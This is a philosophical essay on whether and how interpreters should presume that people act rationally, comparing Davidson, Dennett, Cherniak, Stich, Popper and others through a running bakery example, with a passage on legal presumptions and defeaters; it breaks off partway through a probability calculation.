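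Stephen Stich, whom Thagard and Nisbett quote, sets a similar limit. We can comfortably describe people's errors in terms of beliefs and desires if we can imagine making them ourselves, and only errors we cannot imagine making undermine such descriptions. But this test depends on how good the interpreter's imagination is. Thagard and Nisbett mention a people who believe that sex and procreation are unrelated. If an interpreter pictures only what these people can see around them, he may be unable to imagine believing it. If he also pictures growing up among others who believe it, he probably can. But then he is relying less on his own mind than on a theory of how people acquire beliefs from those around them, and he needs evidence for that theory.

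### Minimal rationality

An interpreter who can attribute mistakes to Ana could keep attributing them until she was left with very little good reasoning. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how much she must keep to have beliefs and desires at all. He starts with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. To predict this, Holmes must assume that his opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it and can draw the obvious conclusion, but he doesn't have to assume that his opponent never forgets anything.

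Cherniak contrasts this with an ideal condition, which requires an agent to do everything that, by her own beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. To meet it, she would have to draw every conclusion she needed to choose those actions. Some logicians have used an even stronger condition, which requires her to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. No creature with finite memory and time could meet this stronger condition, because every belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining and it is raining", and so on without end.

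Requiring people to draw all the useful conclusions from their beliefs is still too strong. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic. They failed to find out, but we don't deny that they believed the axioms. It would also be foolish for someone with limited time to try to draw every useful conclusion, since she would usually have something more urgent to do.

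Assuming perfect rationality is not always as harmless as using the ideal gas laws, which real gases nearly obey. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, approaches Cherniak's argument by distinguishing purely quantitative, reversible simplifications from irreversible ones. If perfect rationality were a reversible simplification, Dennett's observer could start from it and subtract Ana's limitations. He cannot do this in a case like Goldbach's conjecture, because he doesn't know what a perfect reasoner would conclude either. Cherniak suspects that theorists overlook how far people depart from the ideal for this reason.

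At the other extreme, we could say that a person believes whatever she would affirm, and require no inferences from her. Suppose someone affirms that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. She knows that she is standing below the dam, and she wants to live. On this view, she could believe all of this without ever concluding that the dam will break, and we would have no reason to expect her to run. If none of her beliefs ever led her to any conclusion, they would not help us predict what she does, and Cherniak denies that she would have any beliefs at all.

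Since we do predict people's behaviour from their beliefs, and no finite creature could be ideally rational, Cherniak concludes that we presume something between ideal rationality and none. An agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that are appropriate given her beliefs and desires. She must also draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from her beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies among them. No particular inference is required, except perhaps a few very obvious ones. But she has to choose useful inferences to attempt, because a creature that only ever inferred "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining" would have no beliefs, even though it made no errors in reasoning.

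Cherniak's condition is much weaker than a standard for reasoning well. He thinks a person ought to draw every useful conclusion she feasibly can, but still counts as having beliefs if she sometimes forgets to. His condition also allows for circular preferences, like Ana's among rye, sourdough and white. Davidson doubted that we could ever clearly say what should convince us that someone had such preferences. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways that inconsistent preferences explain best.

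"Some, but not all" is vague until we add what we know about human reasoning and memory. We expect people to make easy inferences more often than hard ones, and to do better when they have all the premises in mind at once. Suppose Ana wants the nearest rye loaf. She heard a month ago that the nearest bakery sells rye on Saturdays, and hasn't thought about it since. If she walks past the bakery this Saturday, that is an ordinary lapse. But if she walks past while thinking both that it is Saturday and that the bakery sells rye on Saturdays, the interpreter should suspect that he has misidentified one of her beliefs or desires.

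### Bad rules that still explain

Cherniak holds that an agent must reason well some of the time. Grüne-Yanoff thinks an explanation does not need even this. He replaces the rationality requirement with an "intelligibility requirement", which says that the explainer must find a rule of inference that leads from the attitudes he attributes to the agent to what she intends to do. The rule must apply to more than one occasion and must not license every conclusion, but it need not be a good rule.

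One of his examples is a wishful thinker. She speaks English competently, but often, just after seeing that something is so, she says that it isn't. Her remarks make no sense until we learn that on these occasions she also believes that the thing would lead to something else, which she badly wants to avoid. We can then attribute the following rule to her:

1. She believes that if *p*, then *q*.
2. She desires that not *q*.
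3. So she believes that not *p*.

Suppose Ana sees through the window that the far bakery has no rye left, and believes that if it has none, she will have to go without. She hates the thought of going without, so she concludes that there must be some rye in the back. The rule she follows resembles a valid inference (if *p* then *q*; not *q*; so not *p*), except that her desire that *q* be false replaces the premise that it is false. No standard of good reasoning permits this. But the rule explains why she goes in and asks, and it leads us to expect similar denials elsewhere, such as denying that her train is late when the delay would make her miss a wedding.

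Grüne-Yanoff attributes a simpler rule to the German villagers who imitated their neighbours' way of feeding infants: the people around me do this, so I shall do it. He considers the reply that they were sensibly giving in to social pressure. One woman who moved to Bavaria from northern Germany and breastfed as she always had faced condemnation and threats, and it may have been rational for her to give in. But he argues that such cases were rare and most women raised in the area simply copied their peers.

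This is weak evidence that the women were irrational. If almost everyone follows a custom, threats against those who break it will be rare, however much people fear them. A mother might also have struggled to tell whether feeding or something else caused more infants to die in one village than in the next. But imitation explains what the women did whether or not imitating was rational. Grüne-Yanoff draws a similar lesson from the Wason card task, in which most people fail to check a card that could prove a rule false.

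His proposal depends mainly on the ban on rules that license every conclusion. He illustrates it with "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented to mock certain theories of meaning. Tonk borrows one rule from "or" and another from "and". From "it is Saturday" we may infer "it is Saturday tonk the far bakery sells rye", just as we may add anything we like after "or". From that we may infer "the far bakery sells rye", just as we may detach either half of an "and". We could equally have inferred that the far bakery sells no rye, or anything else. If Ana reasoned with tonk, any belief would lead her to every other, and an interpreter could account for any walk she took equally well, so he would not have explained any of them.

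Grüne-Yanoff's requirement is weaker than Cherniak's in one respect. Consider someone who reasons only by affirming the consequent, inferring *p* from "if *p* then *q*" and *q*. She could be intelligible on Grüne-Yanoff's account, but Cherniak would deny that she had beliefs, because she never made a sound inference. The requirement is stronger in another respect. Grüne-Yanoff considers it meaningless to say that someone believes a thing and its opposite at the same time, while Cherniak allows a believer some contradictions. Thagard and Nisbett explain how someone could hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything else. In classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, but logic only permits us to draw that conclusion, without requiring us to.

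### Whether a weak presumption excludes anything

If Ana has to draw only some of the conclusions she should, an interpreter can explain any surprising action by saying that she failed to draw one of the others. He could keep saying that she prefers white bread and wants as short a walk as possible, however often she crosses the park for rye. Cherniak himself points out that a creature moving at random would, given enough time, do some of the things appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires. Dennett similarly worried that once we settle for less than perfect rationality, we have nothing to guide us in choosing a lower standard.

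Cherniak adds a second condition to rule out the random creature. An agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given her own beliefs and desires. He replies to Dennett that the standard should come from the particular agent's psychology. We know roughly which inferences people find hard and what they tend to forget, so we can say which failures to expect from Ana and which would count against what we have attributed to her.

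A weak presumption of rationality can also rule out a pattern of behaviour without ruling out any single action. In the bakery example with β = 0.2, Ana would make the long walk on 27% of Saturdays if she preferred white bread. If each Saturday is independent, the chance of her making it on at least nine Saturdays out of ten is about 1 in 18,000. An interpreter who sees this should give up the claim that she prefers white, even though he presumed very little rationality. If she prefers rye, the chance is still only about 2%, so he should also suspect that he has underrated how rational she is.

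This reply works only if the interpreter keeps Ana's beliefs and desires fixed while he counts. Even under a strong presumption, he can give her a new desire every Saturday, and he may be more inclined to. Wiland describes five ways of reinterpreting people as rational, such as saying that someone who seems to hold inconsistent beliefs is merely ambivalent. If one of these is always available, he warns, we may have little or no room to assess anyone as rational or irrational. A presumption therefore gets its content from the limits on changing our account of the agent whenever she surprises us. Level 5 removes one reason for accepting such limits, because it makes any invented desire preferable to a mistake.

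### What an interpreter may not say about Ana

Suppose Ana wants the nearest rye loaf and has looked at the near bakery's "rye bread" sign every morning for a month, but still goes to the far bakery. The table runs roughly from the strongest presumption to the weakest. The order is rough because the principle of humanity, for example, is stricter than level 3 about strange mistakes but less strict about familiar ones.

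| Presumption | What it forbids an interpreter to say |
|---|---|
| Never irrational (level 5) | "She has made a mistake in her reasoning," whatever the evidence. |
| Overwhelming evidence (level 4) | "She is being irrational," after watching only a few walks. |
| As rational as possible | "She is following last year's habit," if a more sensible reason would fit what she does equally well. |
| Principle of humanity | "She read the sign, understood it and concluded from it that the shop has no rye," unless he can imagine doing the same in her place. |
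| Empirical account (level 3) | "She is being irrational," with no evidence of what she is doing instead. |
| Minimal rationality | "She knows where the nearest rye is and wants it, but none of her beliefs or desires ever makes a difference to what she does." |
| Intelligibility | "She followed a rule that would have led her to any shop at all," or one that applied only to this Saturday. |
| No special favour (level 2) | "She is probably irrational," because he leaned towards that view before looking at the evidence. |
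| No a priori assumption (level 1) | "She is irrational, because people are," without looking at what she does. |

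## Whether the presumption is a necessary truth, an empirical claim or a rule of method

Suppose the interpreter finds good evidence that Ana crosses the park out of habit. He stops presuming that her Saturday walks are rational, but still presumes that she is rational when she crosses the road and that her neighbours are rational when they buy bread. The evidence has defeated the presumption locally, for one agent and one kind of action. Evidence against presuming that people are rational at all would defeat it globally. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is possible because they disagree about what sort of claim the presumption is.

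The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal surveyed their answers. On his classification, Davidson and Dray consider the assumption of rationality necessary, Hempel considers it empirical, Karl Popper considers it superfluous and Alan Donagan considers it false. Føllesdal also had his own answer, and in *Intentionality and rationality* (1986) he returned to the question of what status the assumption should have.

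These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they are not all about the same statement. A single irrational act by anyone makes "Everyone always acts rationally" false, but "Ana acted rationally on Saturday" could still be true. "Whatever has beliefs is largely rational" could be true even if everybody made mistakes every day.

### Hempel, Dray and Donagan

Hempel's empirical claim is the line of Schema R that describes Ana as a rational agent at the time. It attributes a disposition to her, much as we do to a glass when we call it fragile, and her behaviour can count against it. If she had a high fever on Saturday, or often does things that defeat her own purposes, we have reason to doubt that she had the disposition. Global defeat is also possible, because if very few people turned out to have the disposition, we would have to withdraw most of the explanations that rely on it.

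The test is hard, however, for the same reason that β is hard to estimate. To learn what Ana wants, the observer has to presume that some of her behaviour is rational. Only then can any of the rest count as evidence that she is irrational.

Føllesdal's label fits Dray only in part. Dray did not think that people are necessarily rational, since he allowed that some actions have no rationale. But he did think that an explanation by reasons must show that the action was the thing to do. Evidence can defeat his standing presumption in a particular case, and could presumably defeat it in general if historians looked for people's reasons and hardly ever found any. Neither kind of defeat would change what an explanation by reasons has to show.

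One clear exception refutes the claim that people always act rationally, but it does not settle whether we should presume rationality. Some shops are closed on Saturday mornings, but it is still sensible to set out for the baker's without telephoning first. To defeat the presumption, exceptions would have to be very common or easy to predict.

### Davidson's constitutive argument

Davidson went further than Dray. He held that nothing counts as having beliefs and desires at all unless it is largely rational. Ludwig sets out the case for this constitutive claim, which has roughly four steps:

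1. *A belief is the belief it is partly because of the other beliefs around it.* We would not say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, and much else of the kind.
2. *The relations that matter are largely rational ones.* Some beliefs support others or rule them out. A desire for rye, together with a belief about who sells it, gives Ana a reason to go there.
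3. *The more of these relations are missing, the less reason we have to attribute any particular belief or desire.*
4. *So if someone seemed to be massively irrational, there would be no beliefs or desires left to interpret.*

A woman might say, "The far bakery sells rye," but also say that rye is a kind of weather, take her letters to the bakery to post them, and conclude that she has no feet because the bakery is open. If she went on like this, we would have no idea what she believes about the far bakery, or whether her words express a belief at all. It would be odd to say that she believes exactly what Ana believes but reasons badly from it.

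The argument allows for ordinary mistakes. Rorty (2005), reviewing *Problems of Rationality*, explains that on Davidson's view a belief or desire is irrational only as part of a larger pattern. If Ana believes that the near bakery has no rye, her belief is irrational only because of her other beliefs, such as those about the sign in its window. To find the mistake, an interpreter must already have understood most of the rest of the pattern. Ludwig replies similarly to psychologists who conclude from experiments that people are irrational. They can count an answer as a mistake only if they assume that the person understood the task and was responding to it sensibly.

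The argument is much better at showing that a believer needs *some* coherence than that she needs a lot. Ludwig concedes that examples like the gun do not rule out an agent who has many inconsistent beliefs or reasons badly most of the time. To rule her out, he asks us to imagine someone's outlook gradually becoming less coherent, and to notice that we grow less willing to call her an agent. He adds that "agent" is vague, so we should not expect a precise point at which she stops being one.

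Stich, following Cherniak, tried to imagine people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. If such people are possible, there is no fixed set of inferences that every thinker must make. Ludwig replies that such people could not have our concepts. Someone who cannot see that "it is Saturday and it is raining" implies "it is raining" does not mean by "and" what we do, so she cannot be making our difficult inferences with it either. This seems right, but it only shows that each concept requires a few simple inferences, and a person could make all of them and still plan her life very badly.

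### Measuring length and measuring preference

Davidson also compared attributing attitudes to people with assigning lengths to objects. Grüne-Yanoff calls the analogy "notoriously murky", but reconstructs it as follows. Numbers can represent lengths because "longer than" behaves like "greater than". In particular, both are transitive. If rod X were longer than Y, Y longer than Z, and Z longer than X, we would need numbers such that *x* > *y* > *z* > *x*, and there are none. A theory of rigid objects rules out such rods. Similarly, we use sentences to keep track of what people believe and want. Davidson concluded that we can do so only if we have a theory on which a person's beliefs, desires and decisions are related to one another roughly as the sentences are.

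The comparison is closest for preferences, which we can represent by numbers. Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's method for working out from someone's preferences how probable she thinks various things are and how much she values them. According to Rorty, the probabilities form a ratio scale, as lengths do, so it makes sense to say that Ana thinks rain is twice as likely as snow. The values form only an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius. We can compare how much more she values rye bread than white with how much more she values white than no bread, but we cannot say that she wants rye twice as much as white.

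No numbers can represent Ana's circular preferences (rye over sourdough, sourdough over white, white over rye), because the number for rye would have to be greater than itself. Philosophers often object that such preferences are costly, since a trader could charge her a penny for each swap and keep her swapping for ever. Davidson raised the more radical objection that circular preferences undermine what we mean by saying that she prefers one loaf to another, because they break the connection between preference and choice. When all three loaves are on the shelf, she prefers another loaf to whichever one she takes.

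Grüne-Yanoff answers by citing T. Schwartz, who showed in 1972 how to connect choices systematically with intransitive preferences. One rule of this kind is to choose from the smallest group of options such that nothing outside the group is preferred to anything in it. Suppose there is also a stale loaf, which Ana likes less than the other three. The smallest such group is then the three fresh loaves, so she will take one of them. If only rye and sourdough are left beside the stale loaf, she will take the rye. An observer who attributes these circular preferences to her can therefore predict her choices and find out if he is wrong.

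This is a good reply to Davidson's claim about transitivity. It weakens his wider argument less, because the rule still connects Ana's preferences with what she does. If she took the stale loaf as often as any other, and chose at random whenever two loaves were left, we would have no reason to say that she had these preferences. Grüne-Yanoff can accept this, since his intelligibility requirement already includes a regular connection between attitudes and actions. A defender of Davidson might reply that choosing the option one prefers, when there are only two, is already slightly rational, and the disagreement would then be partly about what "rational" means.

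The analogy with length also supports a weaker conclusion than Davidson wanted. Grüne-Yanoff notes that experience confirms the theory of rigid objects. Most things could have stretched and shrunk when we moved them, and assigning them fixed lengths would then have been of little use. Similarly, we might accept that preferences must have a certain structure if numbers are to represent them, and still need evidence that Ana's preferences have it.

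### Dennett on design and evolution

Dennett based his argument for the presumption on how agents came to be as they are. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) begins with a chess computer too complicated for its opponent to predict from its program. If the opponent expects the computer to make the most rational move, he assumes that it will work as designed and that the design is good.

For living things, natural selection takes the place of the designer. Dennett imagines landing on a distant planet where things move about, multiply and decay, but may otherwise be nothing like us. If we had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them, we could expect them to respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. We could then find out what endangers and sustains them, infer what they want and what information would be useful to them, and predict what they would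 do. We would not have to assume they share any peculiarly human tastes or weaknesses.

Dennett also argued, as Cherniak later did, that we cannot predict what a creature will do from its beliefs unless it draws conclusions from them. A mouse that believes there is a cat at one hole and cheese at the other might do something "utterly stupid" if it drew no conclusions from those beliefs. This argument resembles Davidson's, but Dennett calls the decision to treat something as a rational agent pragmatic, and "not intrinsically right or wrong". Evidence can show that the decision is not useful. In Dennett's account, we first revise our view of what a person knew or wanted and question her rationality last, but in extreme cases we stop treating her as a rational agent.

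### Stich's objection

Stich argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011) that whichever standard of rationality Dennett's observer uses will be either too strong for people to meet or useless for prediction.

Suppose first that an agent is rational if she reasons as logic and decision theory require. People fall short of this, as Cherniak also argued, and we easily describe their failures in terms of belief. When a neighbour's boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. This is a counterexample to Dennett's claim that we question people's rationality last.

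Stich grants that some failures of inference are harder to accept than others. Otto, a factory worker, has to memorise the instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. Nobody would be satisfied if he said that he had remembered the instruction, seen the light and paid attention, but that it had never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would look for a hidden motive. Oscar, a safety engineer, also missed an implication. His data implied that there would be an explosion, but deriving this required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later, so we don't find his failure puzzling.

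Dennett could say instead that a way of forming beliefs is rational if natural selection favours it. Evolved creatures would then be rational more or less by definition. But natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or well supported. Suppose an animal falls ill after eating a berry and comes to believe that all similar-looking berries are poisonous, when only one in twenty is. Where there is plenty of other food, this false belief does the animal little harm and may save its life. To predict what such an animal believes, we would need to study its body, surroundings and history in detail. But Dennett recommended treating things as rational agents for cases where a detailed study of how they work is impractical.

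Stich also doubts that we know what it means to say that a creature *ought* to have a particular belief. Should a frog believe that a fly is passing on its right, that food is passing on its right, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth?

Dennett resisted the suggestion that he should set a lower standard. He compared it to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves in a legal game. But in a later paper, quoted by Stich, he granted that we correct our attributions with what we have learned about people, while insisting that this knowledge is "laid over" a framework of norms. He also declined to define rationality by logic or by evolution. In 1987, in a passage Grüne-Yanoff quotes, he used "rational" as "a general-purpose term of cognitive approval". On this account, our ways of thinking have to work most of the time in the contexts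 where we use them, which leaves room for occasional slips. But he also held that when we are not rational, our states of mind cannot be described in ordinary terms of belief and desire.

The example of the lemonade seller suggests that explaining a mistake can require both norms and experience. Suppose Stich pays a quarter for a 10-cent lemonade and the boy gives him 13 cents change. The boy may believe that 25 minus 10 is 13, or that the coins he has counted out add up to 15. He might deny both if we asked him, and there may be no exact answer. Yet "he got the sum wrong" still explains why Stich is two cents short. We need the correct sum to see what the boy was trying to do, as Dennett's framework of norms would lead us to expect. We also need experience of children to know how often they get such sums wrong, since we can't learn this from a theory of how one ought to subtract.

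Stich prefers to drop the ideal standard. He thinks that when we say what someone believes, we compare her state of mind with one that we might be in ourselves, so we have trouble only with errors we cannot imagine making. On this account, we may hesitate to call Ludwig's increasingly incoherent person an agent because she is becoming too different from us, rather than too irrational. To separate the two explanations, we could imagine someone who sees every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic at a glance. She is more rational than we are but very unlike us, so if Stich is right, we should find it hard to say what she believes. Perhaps we would, but our intuitions about such a person seem too weak to settle the question.

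### Popper's flustered driver

In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), Popper argued that social scientists mostly explain types of event by building simplified models of typical situations. A model of lunar eclipses can use a lamp for the sun and two wooden balls for the earth and moon, but it needs laws of motion to make it move. To make a model of a social situation move, Popper needed only the principle that people act appropriately to the situation. He called this principle "almost empty" because the situation already includes people's aims and whatever relevant knowledge is available to them.

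That remark may be why Føllesdal classified Popper as thinking the assumption superfluous, but the label fits the paper badly. Popper called the principle an "integral part of every, or nearly every, testable social theory", though he also thought it was false. His counterexample is a flustered driver who keeps trying to park when there is no space.

His policy is nevertheless that when a theory fails a test, we should blame the model and spare the principle. He gave several reasons for this:

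- The model says more about the world and is easier to test. We learn little from hearing once again that people do not always act appropriately.
- The principle is usually close to the truth. When a theory goes badly wrong, the model is therefore likely to be mainly responsible.
- If we replaced the principle with another, we could build our models almost any way we liked.
- Tests compare whole theories, and most competing theories have the principle in common.

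Popper argued that incompetent leaders usually act appropriately to the situation as they see it, and that the historian should explain why they saw it so badly. He was responding to Winston Churchill's remark that wars are only ever lost, never won, which might suggest a model of war in which leaders act inappropriately. Popper thought we can try to understand even a madman's actions by the madman's aims and his "madly mistaken view" of his situation.

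Does the policy protect the principle from evidence? Suppose a town planner's model predicts that drivers will leave a car park when it is full, but they keep circling. Make the simplifying assumption that the prediction succeeds if the model is right and the drivers act appropriately, and fails otherwise. Suppose also that the planner was 95% confident beforehand that the drivers would act appropriately, and that this is independent of whether her model is right. What she should conclude then depends on how well she had tested the model:

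| Confidence in the model beforehand | Chance that the model is wrong, after the failure | Chance that the drivers did not act appropriately, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 69% | 34% |
| 99% | 17% | 84% |

(The chances in a row can add up to more than 100%, because both things may have gone wrong.)

Popper's policy is sensible for the first row, and social scientists' models are often no better than that. Perhaps the drivers didn't know that the car park was full, or expected someone to leave soon. But suppose the planner puts up a sign saying that it is full, checks that drivers have read it and finds that nobody is about to leave. If they still circle, she should start to suspect the drivers. If she always blamed the model, she couldn't learn that the drivers were at fault.

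The policy protects the principle from refutation even more once "the situation" means the situation as the agent sees it. If a madman acts appropriately to his own view of things, the flustered driver seems to as well. Perhaps he sees the next corner as his last hope. Popper argued that this doesn't make the principle a tautology, since a tautology is true and the principle is false. But he could know it was false only by holding fixed what the driver wanted and knew. An investigator who can always revise those assumptions will never find a counterexample.

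Grüne-Yanoff describes a more flexible rule of method, under which an investigator may begin by assuming that people are rational and then weaken or drop the assumption where it fails. He quotes the economist Colin Camerer, who advises starting from a bold prediction of standard game theory and extending the theory to explain any behaviour that departs from that prediction. Evidence can then count against the assumption of rationality, but only after the investigator has used the assumption to find where people depart from it.

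### Føllesdal's second-order disposition

Føllesdal did not think that we should make people out to be as rational as possible. He thought that people are often irrational but have a second-order disposition towards rationality. They tend to mend their ways if someone points out their irrationality in terms they can understand.

On this view, the interpreter can say that Ana walks past the near bakery out of habit and still regard her as a rational agent. He should expect her to be annoyed with herself when he points at the sign, and to stop there next Saturday if she wants the nearest rye. The lemonade seller will probably hand over the missing two cents. Ludwig likewise remarks that people who fail a well-known reasoning task understand their mistake when someone explains it. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson also thinks that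 a creature can think only if it has the concept of making a mistake by its own standards.

Popper thought something very similar marks a rational *person*, who is ready to correct their beliefs, whereas nothing will correct a madman's. But he insisted that this has nothing to do with the rationality principle. He had a reason to keep them apart, because people who would readily correct a mistake still make it. We cannot predict from Ana's willingness to correct her mistakes which bakery she will go to this Saturday if nobody has yet corrected her. Her willingness helps us to predict her behaviour only where she has had plenty of chances to find out that she was wrong. We might therefore expect her to be better at buying bread, which she does every week, than at buying a house.

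As a claim about people, Føllesdal's proposal is easier to test than most of the others. We can explain the mistake to someone and see whether she corrects it. The qualification "in terms they can understand" creates a loophole, since anyone who persists may not have understood. The interpreter can partly close it by asking her to explain the point in her own words or to find the same mistake in someone else's reasoning. If she can do both and still walks past the nearer bakery every Saturday, either she has another reason for going to the far one or she lacks the disposition in this case.

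### Which positions allow local or global defeat

| Position | Could evidence show that Ana was irrational on Saturday? | Could evidence show that we should stop presuming people to be rational? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes, if most of her other beliefs and desires make sense | No. At most it could show that they have no beliefs or desires |
| Dray | Yes, if a search for her reasons fails | Yes, if such searches nearly always failed |
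| Hempel | Yes | Yes, if few people had the disposition |
| Donagan | Yes | It refutes the claim that people are always rational, but not yet the presumption |
| Dennett | Yes, though we should doubt her rationality last | Yes, if treating people as rational stopped working |
| Popper | Only if we hold her aims and knowledge fixed | No, as a matter of policy |
| Føllesdal | Yes, and we should expect it fairly often | Yes, if people seldom corrected mistakes that they understood |

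Some evidence could bear on the presumption without revealing any irrational behaviour. Dennett imagined discovering that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled from a distance. Stich points out that we could predict the puppets as successfully as before by treating them as rational, but would deny that they believed anything. He concludes that our ordinary notion of belief carries assumptions about what goes on inside the head. If the human brain turned out not to be organised as these assumptions require, then on his view nobody would have beliefs or desires, however sensibly people behaved.

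Such a discovery would not refute Davidson's claim that whatever has beliefs is largely rational, because the claim does not imply that anything in particular has beliefs. For the same reason, the claim does not justify presuming that an unfamiliar creature is rational. An observer has to try interpreting the creature's behavior and see whether he can make sense of it.

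## How the presumption is defeated

Most of the philosophers compared above allow that Ana might have acted irrationally on Saturday. That leaves open how much evidence we would need to conclude that she did, and whether the evidence should change our view of one walk, of how she shops, or of Ana altogether. Lawyers have faced similar problems since Roman times, because courts often have to act on presumptions and need to know when to give them up.

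### Presuming and believing

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, drawing on legal examples, analysed a presumption in 1983 as a rule: given P, proceed as if Q until there is sufficient reason to think otherwise. Bodlović (2019), in *What determines the strength of practical and cognitive presumptions?*, illustrates the pattern with the legal presumption of death:

1. *The basic fact (P).* Steve has been absent for more than seven years without any explanation.
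2. *The rule.* If someone has been absent that long without explanation, presume that he is dead unless there are good reasons to think otherwise.
3. *The presumption (Q).* Presumably, Steve is dead.

Steve's heirs can now divide his estate without proving that he is dead. Anyone who objects has to produce evidence that he is alive.

Scholz (2016), in *Verstehen und Rationalität*, argues that the general principles for interpreting people, including the principle of charity, are rules of this kind. In Ana's case, the basic fact is that she walked to the far bakery, apparently on purpose. The rule is to presume that people who seem to act on purpose are acting rationally on their beliefs and goals. A neighbour who says that Ana was just being silly therefore has to justify this, while one who says that she must have had her reasons does not. But if the second neighbour adds that she wanted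 rye, he needs evidence for that.

Following such a rule is different from believing that Q is probable. As Bodlović points out, an accusation is some evidence of guilt, but courts still presume the accused innocent because they want to avoid punishing innocent people. We can also think something probable without presuming it. Aguiló Regla (2023), in *Presumptions, Legal Argumentation, and Defeasibility*, reserves "presumable" for what we treat as established, so that whoever denies it has to prove another version of events. Someone who merely thinks it 95% likely that Ana acted rationally may keep the other 5% in mind and decline to explain her walk, while someone who presumes that she did goes on to ask what she wanted.

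How strong the presumption should be depends on what we need it for. Suppose Ana tells her bank to move all her savings into an account that pays no interest. The clerk may suspect a mistake, but he should do as she asks unless he has strong evidence that she doesn't understand the instruction, because it would be worse for banks to overrule their customers than to let a few of them lose some interest. Bodlović calls this kind of presumption practical, and measures its strength by how hard it is to rebut. A friend who only wants to understand Ana relies on a cognitive presumption, whose strength depends on how plausible it is. Explanations of action mostly need the cognitive kind, so the harm of offending Ana is no reason to believe that she had a good plan.

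We would still need a rule even if nobody were in a hurry. If an interpreter had to prove that Ana was rational before relying on anything she did, a sceptic could question each piece of evidence in turn. For example, if the interpreter cited what Ana told him, the sceptic could ask how he knew that she was speaking sensibly. Bodlović notes that presumptions stop such a regress by giving a discussion provisional starting points.

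One reason to presume that people are rational rather than irrational is that evidence can defeat this presumption, but could hardly ever defeat the opposite one. Suppose we presumed that people were irrational until someone proved otherwise. To prove that Ana's walk was rational, we would have to know what she wanted, but we could not learn this from what she says or does, since we would be presuming that her words and actions were irrational too. In a passage quoted in *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, Ullmann-Margalit makes a similar comparison to defend a different presumption, in favour of having more knowledge when we act, which she claims leads to better results in the long run than its opposite.

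Scholz denies that a rule is immune to experience just because we need it to interpret anyone. He reports that one critic, Jan Böhm, suspected him of a harmful apriorism on this point, and replies that any particular presumption can fail and that in special cases the rules themselves can turn out not to apply. In an extreme case, the interpreter may have to adopt different concepts. If Ana's arm jerks during a seizure, for instance, a doctor should explain it by what is happening in her brain, not by a goal.

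### Forgetting and sleepwalking

Aguiló Regla uses a story to distinguish several ways of resisting a presumption. A father hires a detective to find his missing son. The detective reports that the son's ship sank in very deep water three months ago, and that rescuers found neither survivors nor bodies and presume that he is dead. The father could *challenge* the presumption by denying that people who disappear in this way are almost always dead. He could *block* it by showing that his son wasn't on board. Or he could accept both points and *defeat* the presumption with evidence that his son is alive, such as a letter posted last week.

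The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds do not support the conclusion in this case, whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose we conclude that a wall is red because it looks red. If the painter tells us that he painted it white, his testimony rebuts our conclusion. If we notice a red lamp shining on the wall, that undercuts our conclusion, because the wall would look red under the lamp even if it were white.

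Suppose Ana comes home with a rye loaf and says she wanted a white one from the near bakery, but forgot and walked past it. Her remark rebuts the presumption that the walk was a rational way of getting what she wanted. It can do so only because we presume the remark itself is a sensible and honest answer to our question.

Other evidence may conflict with her remark. In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock imagines that Jones tells you it is raining and Smith, whom you trust equally, tells you it isn't. Without further evidence, you should believe neither. Suppose a friend whom we trust as much as Ana remembers her saying on Friday that she would cross the park for rye. We should then leave open whether she forgot. So a rebutting defeater can stop us from concluding that Ana acted rationally without proving that she acted irrationally. Pollock thinks that choosing what to do is different, since someone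 faced with two equally good options should pick one rather than do nothing. The bank clerk has to move the money or refuse, so he cannot suspend judgment as Ana's friends can.

Suppose instead that Ana was sleepwalking. Then she wasn't pursuing a goal, so her sleepwalking doesn't show that she pursued one badly. She may still have wanted rye all week, and the far bakery may have been the best place to get it, but we can no longer treat her walk as evidence of either. In Aguiló Regla's terms, we could also say that her sleepwalking blocks the presumption, if we take the basic fact to be that she was acting and not merely that she seemed to be.

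If we discover that Ana forgot, we know that she wanted white bread and failed to get it. If we discover that she was asleep, we can conclude no more about her tastes than we could before she left the house. In a related point about the burden of proof, Bodlović uses Pollock's distinction to argue that an undercutting defeater can make a presumption less plausible without making its opposite any easier to prove. If we learn that Ana often sleepwalks on Saturdays, we have less reason to think that she crossed the park for bread, but no new reason to think that she wanted something else.

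### How an unknown goal protects the presumption

To rebut the presumption, we usually have to know what the agent wanted, as the bakery example shows. As before, the near bakery sells only white bread and the far one only rye. With the earlier utilities and β = 1, the inverse-planning formula gives Ana a 73% chance of going to the far bakery if she prefers rye, and a 0.7% chance if she prefers white. Suppose the observer is 95% confident that she chooses in this fairly rational way, and gives a 5% chance that she chooses at random (β = 0), in which case she goes to the far bakery half the time. He then sees her go there.

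If he already knows that she prefers white bread, the calculation is:

- *Rational, and goes far:* 0.95 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.0064
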